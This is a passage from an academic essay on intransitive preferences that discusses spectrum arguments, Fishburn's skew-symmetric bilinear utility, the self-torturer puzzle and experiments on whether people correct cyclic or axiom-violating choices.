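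His second example covers a much longer period. A is a year of agony, B is 100 years of slightly milder pain, and each later option lasts 100 times as long as the one before, up to Z, which is 10⁵⁰ years of pain barely worse than unconsciousness. Again, each step seems to make things worse, yet Z seems no worse than A.

The harm can also spread over people instead of time. A participant in an online discussion of utility theory would rather have some number of people tortured for years than a thousand times as many tortured for one second less. The participant judges every such step the same way, but would also rather have any number of people suffer a slight, momentary pain than have one person tortured for 50 years. The participant expected that only theoretical arguments against intransitive preferences, not introspection, could change this last preference. Asked to choose from the whole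 series, the participant guessed they would pick the momentary pain because it stands out, not for any defensible reason, and still thought the option next to it was better.

Larry Temkin has a general explanation for such cases. He argues that how good a distribution of benefits and harms is can depend on what it is compared with, a view Voorhoeve (2013) reviews in *Vaulting Intuition*. Length matters more than intensity when J is compared with K, but it hardly counts when J is compared with R, because the difference in intensity is so great. Pummer notes that Temkin based an early version of his argument on an example from Rachels. Rachels (1998) adds that pains of enormously different intensity differ in kind.

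### Large numbers and small differences

An opponent can reply that these intuitions are unreliable. In *Weighing Lives*, Broome (2004) writes that "we have no reason to trust anyone's intuitions about very large numbers", referring to tens of billions of people. The participant's series involves far more people. If it starts with one person and each step takes one second off the torture, the number of people at the end has more than 4.7 billion digits.

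Rachels considers this objection to his second example and shows that three claims cannot all be true:

- A million years of mild pain is worse than three seconds of agony.
- A period of pain is exactly as bad as the sum of its parts, as long as each part lasts at least three seconds.
- 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain is not worse than a year of agony.

A year contains about ten million periods of three seconds. (Rachels puts the number at ten billion, but the argument works either way.) The first two claims therefore imply that 10¹³ years of mild pain (ten million times a million) is worse than a year of agony, and 10⁵⁰ years is far longer. He rejects the first claim because he finds it too hard to judge by intuition and thinks the other two have independent support.

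This brings him close to Edmund Gurney, who held that no amount of moderate pain is as bad as torture. Henry Sidgwick objected that a cautious person would then have to accept any amount of moderate pain to avoid the slightest extra risk of agony, which nobody does. Rachels answers that people tend to disregard small chances. Gurney's view could also be used to defend transitivity, but the defender would have to accept that somewhere between A and Z a slight reduction in pain outweighs a hundredfold increase in its duration.

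Rachels concedes that nobody can easily imagine 10⁵⁰ years, and he relies more on the headaches, the longest of which lasts a day. But arithmetic weakens that example too. Suppose that the badness of a headache is its length multiplied by how bad each minute is. R lasts 288 times as long as J, so J is at least as bad as R only if a minute of J is at least 288 times as bad as a minute of R. Getting from J to R takes only eight steps, so the badness per minute must fall by more than half in at least one of them. A defender of transitivity can say that this step does not make things worse, and that "somewhat less bad" is a misleading description of it.

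Rachels thinks eight reductions are more than enough to get from J to R. If eight are too few, one can add steps, but each one doubles the length of the headache. After twenty doublings the last headache lasts ten years and is no longer obviously better than five minutes of migraine. So the differences in pain may be too large for every step to be for the worse if there are few steps, and if there are many, the argument again depends on judgments about lengths of time nobody has experienced.

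*Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example* attributes the cycle partly to a shortcut called similarity-based decision-making. When two options are alike in one respect and clearly different in another, people ignore the similarity and decide by the difference. Headaches J and K feel about equally painful, so people choose the shorter one. J and R differ greatly in both pain and length, so the shortcut does not apply. The employer who ignored small gaps in IQ used the same shortcut.

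Rachels denies that his steps are too small to matter. Arguments about heaps and baldness depend on changes that individually make no difference, such as the loss of one hair, whereas each of his steps makes the pain noticeably milder. He claims that the longer duration outweighs this improvement. The shortcut may explain how someone first reached the nine judgments, but a person is no longer using it if they give full weight to the reduction in pain at each step and still judge every step to be for the worse.

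Hajek and Rabinowicz suggest a way to respect the judgments without accepting a cycle. Some options in such a series may be only "almost better" than their neighbours, meaning that most, but not all, reasonable rankings put them higher. Suppose there are eight rankings of the headaches, all of which put R above J, and that in each ranking a different one of the eight steps is not for the worse. Every step is then for the worse in seven of the eight rankings. No ranking contains a cycle, but a person who goes by the majority at each step will report one. Hajek and Rabinowicz developed the idea for a similar argument about populations. It explains why each step seems convincing even though no reasonable ranking makes every step for the worse, but it does not show which ranking to use.

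### Fred's lunch

Baumann's *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022) gives an example with only three options and no extreme pain. Fred plans to buy a slice of pizza for $2. He remembers that he could have a plate of spaghetti for $4, and he prefers that because the extra $2 hardly matters to him. By the same reasoning, he would rather have saltimbocca, a veal dish that costs $6, than the spaghetti. But the $4 difference between the saltimbocca and the pizza does matter to him, and he is not *that* fond of saltimbocca, so he prefers the pizza.

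Baumann assigns numbers to the differences between meals instead of to the meals themselves:

| Comparison | Taste | Money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti instead of pizza | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca instead of spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Pizza instead of saltimbocca | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

Every total is positive, so Fred has a cycle. The differences in taste add up, but the differences in money do not, because a $4 difference counts far more than twice as much as a $2 difference. Baumann calls such a criterion non-linear. The professor's strengths of 3, 2 and 1 could arise in the same way. Suppose that the step from B to A in rank is worth 4 to him, the step from C to B is worth 3, a $500 difference is worth 1 and a $1,000 difference is worth 8. He then prefers A to B by 4 − 1 = 3, B to C by 3 − 1 = 2, and C to A by 8 − (4 + 3) = 1.

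Baumann concludes that transitivity is required only of people who judge by one criterion, or by several linear ones. Kurt, who cares only about taste, is irrational if he prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach and a peach to a banana, but Fred is not irrational, because his cycle comes from two ordinary features of human choice. Muñoz (2022) likewise argues in *Sources of transitivity* that transitivity can fail even if values never change with context, as long as they have several dimensions that do not simply add up.

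Baumann's argument requires the size of a price difference to matter to Fred in its own right, so that its importance is not the sum of the importance of its parts. If Fred cared only about how much money he had after lunch, his preferences would be transitive, even if a dollar mattered much more to him when he had fewer left. The cost to him of paying $6 instead of $2 would then equal the cost of paying $4 instead of $2 plus the cost of paying $6 instead of $4.

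Baumann defends this by denying that an option has any value by itself. He thinks people can evaluate options only in pairs: "One option is not enough and three options are too many." But many people do seem to care about what they have left. If Fred is one of them, he was wrong to dismiss the first two sums, which make up the $4 he ends up worrying about. Baumann also argues that Fred cannot do better and so is not to blame. That is true only if Fred's preferences are fixed, but Fred could decide that $2 matters a little more than he thought.

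Baumann accepts that a good option must be better than a neutral one, and a neutral one better than a bad one, so a cycle can occur only among options that are all good or all bad. This limit is hard to combine with the spectrum arguments. Suppose every headache comes with the same pleasant evening, which makes J good on balance but does not make up for some of the later headaches. If every step is still for the worse, R must be bad, and a bad option would then be better than a good one, which Baumann rules out. He would have to say that adding the same evening to both sides of every comparison changes at least one judgment.

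### Transitive by definition?

Broome has another objection, which would apply to any cycle of this kind. Baumann reports his argument that "better than" is a comparative like "taller than". A taller person has more height, and amounts of height cannot form a cycle. If "better" means "having more goodness", amounts of goodness cannot form a cycle either.

Not every comparison works like this. One example uses three spinners, each with three equal sectors. The first shows 2, 4 and 9, the second 1, 6 and 8, and the third 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second in five of the nine possible cases, and the second beats the third and the third beats the first equally often. "More likely to win than" therefore allows cycles, because a spinner's chance of winning depends on which spinner it faces. Broome would say that "better" does not allow them, and ordinary usage supports him.

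Rachels accepts that the picture of value as a line may have become part of what people mean by "better". If so, he thinks they should revise the concept, just as physicists gave up absolute simultaneity even though it may have been part of what people meant by "time". Temkin suggests leaving "better than" alone and using a similar, intransitive concept wherever the old one doesn't fit. Both proposals are coherent, but they are worth adopting only if there are convincing counterexamples to transitivity.

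Broome's argument also concerns goodness, whereas the professor's cycle consists of preferences. Baumann points out that people can prefer something worse without realising it. If "better" only means "preferred", its meaning gives no reason to think that preferences are transitive. So the professor can accept everything Broome says about meaning and keep his cycle, unless he also thinks that each preference matches which job is better for him. At least one of the three preferences would then be mistaken, though he could not tell which from the meaning of "better".

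### A utility function for pairs

Baumann leaves open what a decision theory without transitivity would look like. Peter Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, had already developed one. Instead of giving each option a number, he gives a number φ(X, Y) to each ordered pair. The number is positive when the agent prefers X to Y, and zero when the agent is indifferent. It must satisfy two conditions:

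- Skew-symmetry: φ(Y, X) = −φ(X, Y). Swapping the options changes only the sign, and comparing an option with itself gives zero.
- Bilinearity: for two lotteries p and q, φ(p, q) is the average over all pairs of outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In symbols, φ(p, q) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ qⱼ φ(oᵢ, oⱼ).

The theory is therefore known as skew-symmetric bilinear, or SSB, utility. Expected-utility theory is the special case in which φ(X, Y) = u(X) − u(Y). In that case the values around any loop add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive. SSB utility in general allows them all to be positive, so the professor can have φ(A, B) = 3, φ(B, C) = 2 and φ(C, A) = 1.

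These numbers record how strongly he feels, but they also imply preferences between lotteries. If they are right, he is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 2/5 chance of A and a 3/5 chance of C, since −3 × 2/5 + 2 × 3/5 = 0. He is also indifferent between A and a lottery with a 1/4 chance of B and a 3/4 chance of C. Those two indifferences fix the ratios of all three numbers, so he should also be indifferent between C and a lottery with a 2/3 chance of A and a 1/3 chance of B. If he isn't, no SSB function fits his preferences. Like the scores from the repair procedures, strengths based on how much he would regret each choice may fail this test.

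Some people have cyclic preferences between lotteries even though they can rank all the prizes. Blavatskyy (2006), in *Axiomatization of a Preference for Most Probable Winner*, studies people who prefer whichever lottery is more likely to give the better outcome. If the spinners paid out in dollars, such a person's preferences between them would form a cycle, even though the person prefers more money to less and each spinner pays $5 on average. To represent these preferences, let φ be 1 when the first prize is larger and −1 when it is smaller. The first spinner then beats the second by 5/9 − 4/9, or 1/9.

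### A lottery that nothing beats

SSB utility guarantees the professor a maximal lottery, meaning a lottery over the contracts to which he prefers no other lottery. He still has no best contract, because for each contract there is another he prefers.

The proof uses the minimax theorem, which von Neumann published in 1928. It considers a game in which two players each secretly choose a lottery over the contracts. If the first chooses p and the second chooses q, the second pays the first φ(p, q), or receives money if that number is negative. The theorem implies that this game has a value v, meaning that the first player has a lottery p* that guarantees at least v, and the second has one that limits the first to at most v. Because φ is skew-symmetric, the two players are in the same position, so v must be zero. Therefore φ(p*, q) ≥ 0 for every lottery q, which makes p* maximal. The argument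 works for any finite number of options.

To find the professor's maximal lottery, let a, b and c be the chances it gives to A, B and C. Comparing each contract with the lottery gives

φ(A, lottery) = 3b − c,
φ(B, lottery) = 2c − 3a,
φ(C, lottery) = a − 2b.

None of these can be positive, or he would prefer that contract to the lottery. So c is at least 3b, 3a is at least 2c, and 2b is at least a. All three conditions can hold only as equalities, which gives a = 1/3, b = 1/6 and c = 1/2. A then ties with the lottery because 3 × 1/6 − 1/2 = 0, B because 2 × 1/2 − 3 × 1/3 = 0, and C because 1/3 − 2 × 1/6 = 0. By bilinearity, every other lottery over the contracts ties with it too.

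C, the assistant professorship, has the highest chance, although it came last under the repair that reversed the weakest preference. Each contract's chance is proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two. The professor prefers A to B so strongly that any chance of B makes A attractive by comparison. A chance of C offsets this because he prefers C to A, but C must be three times as likely as B.

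Fishburn's theory keeps some of the advantages of expected utility, including continuity and numbers to calculate with, but it gives up independence as well as transitivity. Anyone with a strict cycle must give up independence to have a maximal lottery. The professor also no longer has a value for each contract by itself, and what he should choose depends on the whole list of available contracts. If only A and B are available, he should take A.

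The draw causes another difficulty. Before it, he prefers no other option to the lottery. Afterwards he holds a particular contract and prefers another, so the dean can start selling him swaps again. To act on the maximal lottery, he has to treat its result as final. *Decision Analysis under States-Additive SSB Preferences* (1987) gives a general form of this restriction. Linear programming can find the best choice once the whole decision is written as a table of complete plans. The familiar method of working backwards from the end of a decision tree is available when preferences are transitive.

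Regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, also uses a function of pairs, but it compares what an agent gets with what the agent would have got from another choice in the same event. Suppose three events are equally likely. The first gamble pays $300, $200 and $100 in those events, the second $200, $100 and $300, and the third $100, $300 and $200. The second gamble is $100 worse than the first in two events and $200 better in the other. Someone who regrets missing $200 more than twice as much as missing $100 will prefer the second to the first, and for the same reason the third to the second and the first to the third. As lotteries, the three gambles are identical, since each gives an equal chance of the same three prizes. Fishburn's theory for lotteries therefore treats them as equal, because φ(p, p) is always zero. When the gambles depend on independent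 draws, the two theories take the same mathematical form.

Fishburn's approach has to give up the principle of dominance, on which a gamble is preferred if it gives a better outcome in every event. Regret theory can keep it. The three gambles on the contracts in the first section formed a cycle in which each gave the professor a better contract than the next in every event. If the events are equally likely, the gambles are also identical as lotteries, so Fishburn's approach requires him to be indifferent between them, while dominance requires a preference. Baumann finds it implausible to prefer one of them and would weaken the dominance principle.

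### Excluding the clearly inferior options

A less demanding response is to exclude only the clearly inferior options instead of looking for a best one. The uncovered-choice rule, which Gustafsson considers and which comes from the theory of voting and tournaments, does this without using how strong the preferences are. Option A covers option B if the agent prefers A to B and also prefers A to every option that B is preferred to. The rule permits any option that no other option covers.

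None of the professor's three contracts covers another, so the rule lets him take any of them. He prefers B to C, for example, but B does not cover C because C beats A and B does not. If A−, the full professorship minus $20, is also on the list, he may not choose it, because A covers it. He prefers A to A−, and A also beats B, the only contract that A− beats. An older rule by Thomas Schwartz would let him choose A−. It permits every member of the smallest group in which no member is beaten by an option outside it, and A− belongs to the same loop as the three contracts.

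Baumann is equally permissive about the original three. He thinks rationality requires Fred to have lunch but not any particular lunch, so Fred should just pick one. Rachels thinks the options themselves may sometimes favour a choice. For example, someone who can choose from the whole series between A and Z might have special reason to avoid agony, because a much milder pain is available. If no such reason exists, he says, all the options are equally wise choices without being equally good. The professor can then sign any contract, but he can't justify his choice in the usual way, by saying it was the best one available.

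The uncovered-choice rule is also of little use if the professor applies it separately to each offer. Once he holds B and has passed up A for good, no available option covers A−, so the rule lets him pay for it. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, therefore suggests applying the rule to the whole series, so that an agent must not foreseeably end up with an option covered by another that was available along the way. This sometimes requires people to refuse an option they prefer to the one they hold. Thoma does not find that strange, since anyone who picks one of three contracts in a cycle already passes up another that they prefer.

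### The self-torturer

In Baumann's version of the problem, the coffee drinker gets one more cent for each extra grain of sugar, so she prefers each cup to the one before it. But she would rather have one grain and a cent than 10,000 grains and $100.

Warren Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, gave this structure a more serious form. In the usual version, a man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. At 0 he feels nothing, and at 1,000 he is in excruciating pain. Once a week he can try out all the settings and then move up by one for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He cannot confidently tell any two neighbouring settings apart by how they feel, so he always prefers to take the money and move up. But he prefers 0 with no money to 1,000 with $10 million. If he follows his preferences every week, after about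 19 years he will be rich but in excruciating pain, and he would give back all the money to return to 0.

In *The real puzzle of the self-torturer*, Chrisoula Andreou (2015) argues that the usual account of what goes wrong is misleading. On that account, a series of rational choices leads the self-torturer to an option he likes less than the one he started with. But his preferences form a cycle, so he likes every option less than some other. If he can rationally stop at setting 50 although he prefers 51, it is hard to see why preferring 0 would make it irrational to end up at 1,000. Andreou points out that we can't even say 1,000 is far down his ranking, because cyclic preferences don't give him one.

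Andreou's solution adds another kind of attitude. Besides comparing options, people put them into categories such as terrible, good or great. The self-torturer's categories do not form a cycle, even if their boundaries are vague. He might rate no pain and no money as acceptable, a mild tingle with a large sum as great, and agony with millions as terrible. Under her principle, he should not end up in a lower category than he could have reached. He may keep preferring the next setting, but rationality requires him to stop acting on this preference while he is still in the highest category.

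This principle has to apply to the whole series of choices rather than to each week, because no single step takes him clearly from great to merely good. Andreou therefore rejects the assumption that only what can still happen matters, as defenders of resolute choice do. Her categories are less help to the professor. The three contracts and A− may all be good, so the categories alone give him no reason to keep his $20. For such cases Andreou has a separate principle, which forbids ending up with an option that differs from another available one only by being worse in one respect.

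Thoma thinks Andreou could do without the categories. A setting with little pain and a good deal of money should cover a setting with torturous pain, because the man prefers it and it compares at least as well with every other setting. So he has to avoid the terrible settings if he applies the uncovered-choice rule to the whole series. Thoma's solution uses only the man's preferences, but he has to compare distant settings as well as neighbouring ones.

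Defenders of transitivity deny that the man needs either solution. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, argues on their behalf that the payments become less valuable to him as he gets richer, while the pain keeps increasing. At some point the next $10,000 is worth less to him than avoiding the extra pain, and he should stop before taking it. Suppose setting n is worth 20√n − n to him. The best setting is then 100, with a value of 100. The value falls to zero again at 400, and at 1,000 it is about −368. These values fit the story and contain no cycle. The man is wrong to claim that he *always* prefers the next setting.

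With these figures, moving from 100 to 101 leaves him only 0.0025 worse off, which would explain why the mistake is so hard to notice. But Budolfson also describes a case that favours Andreou. Someone who starts at the best setting is offered $10,000, once only, to move up by one. It may seem rational to accept, even knowing that the next setting is slightly worse overall, because the money is significant and the extra pain isn't. Anyone who finds this convincing needs a principle under which significant gains outweigh insignificant losses. But applying that principle a thousand times leads to agony, so something like Andreou's categories or Thoma's rule has to override it at some point.

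Neither side can tell the man where to stop. Budolfson doubts that anyone could find the best setting, or even come close to it, before living with the pain and the money for a while, and by then it may be too late. A precise optimum would not help him if he could not locate it, nor would a category with vague edges if he recognised it only after leaving it.

Thoma raises a further doubt about every theory that starts from cyclic preferences. People usually form a preference only late in deliberation, after considering the reasons for and against each option. They can make mistakes along the way, so a preference may misrepresent what they care about, even by their own standards. Rationality should then serve those underlying concerns, which for the professor are rank and salary. If his cycle accurately reflects how he cares about them, as Baumann believes Fred's does, he can keep it and pick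 any of the contracts. If it comes from weighing the same $500 differently each time, a theory that preserves all three preferences would also preserve his mistake.

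## What people do when shown their own inconsistency

At a conference in Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais presented the statistician Leonard Savage with some choices between gambles, and Savage's answers violated independence, an axiom of his own theory. Savage decided that one of his preferences was a mistake and changed that answer, keeping the axiom. His preferences were not circular, since that would have violated a different axiom, transitivity. But he is the best-known example of someone repairing a preference because of an inconsistency, and psychologists and economists have since tested whether other people would do the same.

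### Savage and the Allais problem

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage describes the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, in which the prize depends on the number drawn.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

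Savage at first preferred gamble 1 to gamble 2, because he did not want to risk a certain fortune for the chance of a larger one. He also preferred gamble 4 to gamble 3, because it offers five times as much money at almost the same odds. No utility function fits both preferences. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires 0.11 × u($500,000) to be greater than 0.10 × u($2,500,000), and the second requires it to be smaller.

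Savage then noticed that tickets 12 to 100 make no difference to either choice. If one of them comes up, gambles 1 and 2 pay the same as each other, and so do gambles 3 and 4. For tickets 1 to 11, both pairs offer the same alternatives: $500,000 for certain, or ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. Savage found that he would take the $500,000, so he kept his preference for gamble 1 but switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3, and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the original answers were reasonable and needed no correction.

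Savage could also have removed the inconsistency by switching from gamble 1 to gamble 2. He chose between the two repairs by asking himself a further question, about the eleven tickets alone, which he could answer clearly. The professor has already compared every pair of contracts, so he would have to find such a question elsewhere, perhaps by asking why he cares about rank and salary.

Savage's other example is closer to the professor's case. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, because the extra $93.85 seems small next to the car's price. Then he realises that he would never spend $93.85 on a radio if he already owned the car. The professor may be dismissing each $500 in the same way.

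### Early experiments

In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon gave people choices designed to make them violate the axioms, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their minds. According to *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026), this experiment and a later one suggested that people find transitivity compelling and want to correct violations of it.

Amos Tversky showed in 1969 that some people's circular choices follow a pattern. His gambles ranged from a 7-in-24 chance of $5 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4. When these people chose between neighbouring gambles, the chances looked almost the same, so they tended to pick the larger prize. When they chose between the two ends of the range, they could see the difference in the chances and picked the likelier prize. When Tversky interviewed them afterwards, most said that people's choices should be transitive, and some found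 it hard to believe that their own were not.

Independence had less support. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem and then showed each an argument against their choice. Few of those who had violated the axiom changed their choices. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024) review this and similar experiments in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* and note that people often found an argument for an appealing violation more persuasive than one for the axiom.

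Slovic and Tversky's choices were hypothetical and their sample was small, but Bayle and colleagues cite two larger experiments by Humphrey and Kruse, from 2024 and 2025, with the same result. In the 2024 experiment, which used real payments, 60 of 147 people began by violating independence. After reading Savage's argument, 32 of them changed their choices to fit the axiom. The other 87 read Allais's argument, and 33 changed to choices that violated it. The number of violators went from 60 to 61. Since people moved in both directions, a change of mind after reading an argument is weak evidence that the first answer was an error.

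### Letting a rule decide

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, showed people where their choices conflicted with rules they had accepted, without presenting arguments. They call a violation of an axiom a mistake if the person would not stand by it after understanding what the axiom implies. Their main experiment had three stages and 110 subjects, mostly students at Ohio State University.

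1. The subjects decided whether to let various rules choose for them. A rule appeared as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries with prizes from $0 to $30. Under the transitivity rule, if a subject picked A over B and B over C, the rule would pick A over C. Anyone who turned down a rule would make that last choice personally.
2. They made 33 choices between actual lotteries, most of which Nielsen and Rehbeck had adapted from experiments in which people violated the axioms.
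3. They saw every conflict between their choices and the rules they had accepted. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

One randomly selected decision determined each subject's payment, so accepting a rule could cost money.

The rules covered six axioms, including transitivity and independence, and each had an opposite. The opposite of transitivity selects C over A for anyone who has chosen A over B and B over C, which makes the preferences circular. If subjects had accepted rules only to please the experimenters or save effort, they should have accepted the opposites too. They accepted the axioms about 85 percent of the time and the opposites about 10 percent. For transitivity, the figures were 83 and 11 percent.

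Accepting an axiom did not make people better at following it. Those who had accepted one violated it 30 percent of the time, and those who had not did so 24 percent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. This is how subjects dealt with the conflicts:

| What the subject did | All six axioms (468 conflicts) | Transitivity (41) | Opposite rules (124) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed choices to fit the rule | 47% | 66% | 20% |
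| Dropped the rule | 13% | 5% | 35% |
| Left the conflict in place | 37% | 17% | 33% |
| Made some other change | 3% | 12% | 11% |

When people resolved a conflict between their choices and an axiom, they usually changed their choices, as Savage had, but when the conflict was with a rule opposite to the axiom, they usually gave up the rule.

Subjects left over a third of their conflicts with the axioms unresolved. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that some were tired. The unresolved share was 31 percent at the first opportunity to revise and 40 percent at the last, though this difference could also be chance. In another version of the experiment, subjects had to pay a dollar to choose for themselves instead of using a rule. They accepted more rules and so faced more conflicts, and the unresolved share rose from 33 to 65 percent. Other subjects may have accepted an axiom as a general guide but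 wanted to make an exception.

### How many cycles people corrected

Subjects corrected 27 of the 41 transitivity violations and dropped the axiom only twice. This may be weaker evidence that people repair cycles than it seems, because 32 of the 41 violations came from a series of choices between one lottery and various sums of money, according to the breakdown by question in Nielsen and Rehbeck's online appendix. The lottery gave a 75 percent chance of $25 and a 25 percent chance of $5, and the sums rose from $14 to $16.50 in steps of 50 cents.

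Someone who takes the lottery over $15, but takes $14.50 over the lottery, has a circular preference as long as they prefer more money to less:

lottery ≻ $15 ≻ $14.50 ≻ lottery.

The subjects answered these questions separately and in random order, and they could not declare a tie. A person who finds the lottery about as good as $15 could easily produce such a loop without having any strict preference except for more money. The inconsistency is also obvious once all the answers are on one screen. Subjects corrected 22 of these 32 violations, and no subject dropped the axiom.

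That leaves nine cycles among three lotteries. Subjects repaired five, kept two, and dropped the axiom in the other two cases. The version with the one-dollar charge adds five more cycles, of which subjects repaired three and kept two. Fourteen cycles, eight of them repaired, are too few to say much about people with cycles like the professor's.

Even some of these fourteen may have been slips. One set offered $8 for certain, a lottery with a 30 percent chance of 50 cents and a 70 percent chance of $11, and a lottery with a 60 percent chance of $6 and a 40 percent chance of $20. The last pays at least $6 and averages $11.60, well above the others. Bayle and colleagues think violations here probably came from inattention, which people can easily recognise and correct, because one option was so clearly better.

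Bayle and colleagues also reanalysed the whole experiment. Nielsen and Rehbeck had pooled all the conflicts, which gave more weight to people with many conflicts and to axioms with many questions. The reanalysis treated each axiom separately and gave each person equal weight. It compared how often people changed their choices to fit an axiom with how often they changed them to fit its opposite. Only transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives did clearly better than their opposites, and the independence axiom did not. The independence of irrelevant alternatives requires anyone who picks an option from three to pick it again when one of the other two is removed.

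Bayle and colleagues suggest that people struggle to see why their choices violate the more complicated axioms. Independence is more complicated than transitivity because it involves mixtures of lotteries. But some of their comparisons had little chance of detecting a difference. For example, another axiom requires people to make the same choice when they face the same question twice, and there were only seven conflicts with its opposite.

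In a new online experiment with 451 people, Bayle and colleagues tested only the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They left out transitivity because too few people had accepted and then violated its opposite to allow a good comparison. Their subjects corrected 21 percent of violations of the axiom and 7 percent of violations of its opposite, compared with 71 and 17 percent by the same measure in the original laboratory experiment. Subjects again corrected violations of the axiom more often, but this time they left most of them uncorrected. More than half of the new subjects also accepted the opposite rule, so many of them may not have understood what they were accepting.

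### People who kept their cycles

In the revised version of their paper, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) argue that Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment exaggerated the appeal of the axioms. In their view, the axioms looked better because they appeared alongside nonsensical opposite rules, and the way the lotteries were displayed hid possible reasons for violating the axioms. Only people who had accepted an axiom could revise their violations of it, which excluded those most likely to reject it. In their new experiment, with 237 people in Bonn, they left out the opposite rules and called the axioms "choice assistants". Every participant reviewed all their choices relevant to an axiom together, whether or not they had violated it.

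The experimenters also lined up the lotteries by event, so that people could see what they might miss. One set of three was:

| | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery X | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Lottery Y | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Lottery Z | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who hates missing a much better prize may prefer Y to X to avoid getting €5 when they could have had €14. They may also prefer Z to Y to avoid getting €3 instead of €9, and X to Z to avoid getting €9 instead of €24. These preferences form a cycle, which regret theory allows. Preferring Y to X makes sense only if differences between small sums matter much more to this person than differences between large ones, because choosing Y also risks getting €14 instead of €24. In an earlier experiment that offered the same choices with smaller prizes, 21 of 100 people chose in this circular pattern.

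In Bonn, 68 percent of participants let the transitivity assistant choose for them, and 28 percent, or 67 people, violated transitivity at least once. Herweg and colleagues call a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the axiom and following it, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still violating it. By this standard, 30 people violated transitivity intentionally and 11 by mistake. The other 26 fit neither category. Some of them accepted the axiom but kept violating it.

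This result is much less favourable to transitivity than Nielsen and Rehbeck's, but "intentional" may be too strong. The label only required a person to turn down the assistant and leave their choices alone. People may turn down an assistant because they want to choose for themselves, and leave their choices alone because they are tired. Across all the axioms in the experiment, fewer than a third of the intentional violations involved any change of mind about the axiom. Counting only people who accepted transitivity at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, lowers the intentional share of the clear cases from 73 percent to just under half.

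Regret is also unlikely to explain the cycles. Another 112 people saw the same lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's format, which does not show how the prizes are paired. If people violated transitivity to avoid regret, they should have done so less often in this format, because they could not see what they might miss. Instead, the proportion who violated it rose to 45 percent, and 83 percent of the clear cases counted as intentional.

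### Ranking retirement plans

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, used larger but hypothetical stakes. They asked 596 Cornell students to choose between retirement investment plans, two at a time. In one version, a safe plan gave them $100,000 a year to live on, while the riskier plans could pay from $52,000 to $225,000. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students repeated the whole exercise.

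When someone's choices formed a cycle, the computer displayed the plans involved and asked whether the person wanted to rank them. The students who attended both sessions were asked this 591 times and gave a ranking 73 percent of the time. Their choices formed 38 percent of the possible cycles at the start and 5 percent at the end of the second session.

A ranking cannot contain a cycle, so anyone who ranked the options removed their cycle. To keep it, they had to tick a box that read "I do not want to rank these options!" Benjamin and colleagues asked people why they refused. In 46 percent of refusals, the person said they did not know which plan they preferred, in 15 percent that the plans were equally good, and in 14 percent that ranking them was too hard. The listed answers did not include having circular preferences, although people could write in another answer.

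Before making their first choices, the students read about a game-show winner who prefers the first of three prizes to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. More than half said they could imagine feeling that way about some choices. But their answers were almost unrelated to how many cycles they later produced, so people who can imagine having a circular preference may be no more likely to have one.

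The students were more stubborn about one of the other axioms, which requires people to make the same choice between two investments whether or not they turned down a safe plan earlier. The students violated it in 14 percent of the possible cases both at the start and at the end. Like Maurice, who minded staying at home only when he could have gone mountaineering, some may have thought that an option changes depending on what a person gave up to get it. But Benjamin and colleagues tested one explanation of this kind, and it did not fit the choices.

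### Seeing a reason or wanting to look consistent

People might correct a cycle because they see something wrong with it, or because they are uncomfortable when an experimenter points out a contradiction. Nielsen and Rehbeck's opposite rules show that people find transitivity more sensible than a rule that demands cycles, but do not separate these motives. Someone who wants only to look consistent still has to give up either the rule or the choices, and will probably give up whichever is less embarrassing to lose. Saying that A need not beat C when A beats B and B beats C sounds foolish, while switching between two small lotteries is hardly embarrassing.

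Benjamin and colleagues compared two sessions, held weeks apart, to see whether people who revise their choices are working out what they really prefer or only getting rid of contradictions. If they are working out what they prefer, revision should make their choices in the two sessions more alike. Otherwise, they could settle on a different ranking each time. Agreement across the sessions rose from 68 percent for the first answers to 72 percent for the final ones. Most students faced different sums of money the second time, but even among those who faced the same sums, agreement rose only from 73 to 78 percent. So people moved towards the same preferences in both sessions, but not very far. Many cycles also came back between the sessions. The average student had 1.1 cycles at the start of the first session, 0.1 at the end of it, and 0.8 at the start of the second.

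The students' own explanations support the view that they were correcting errors, but these explanations concern cases where they had answered the same question differently in two formats, not cycles. In 46 percent of revisions they said they had made a mistake at first, and in 38 percent they said that answering the questions "made me change what I want". About 1 percent of the time, they said they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted, though people trying to please the experimenters might not have admitted it.

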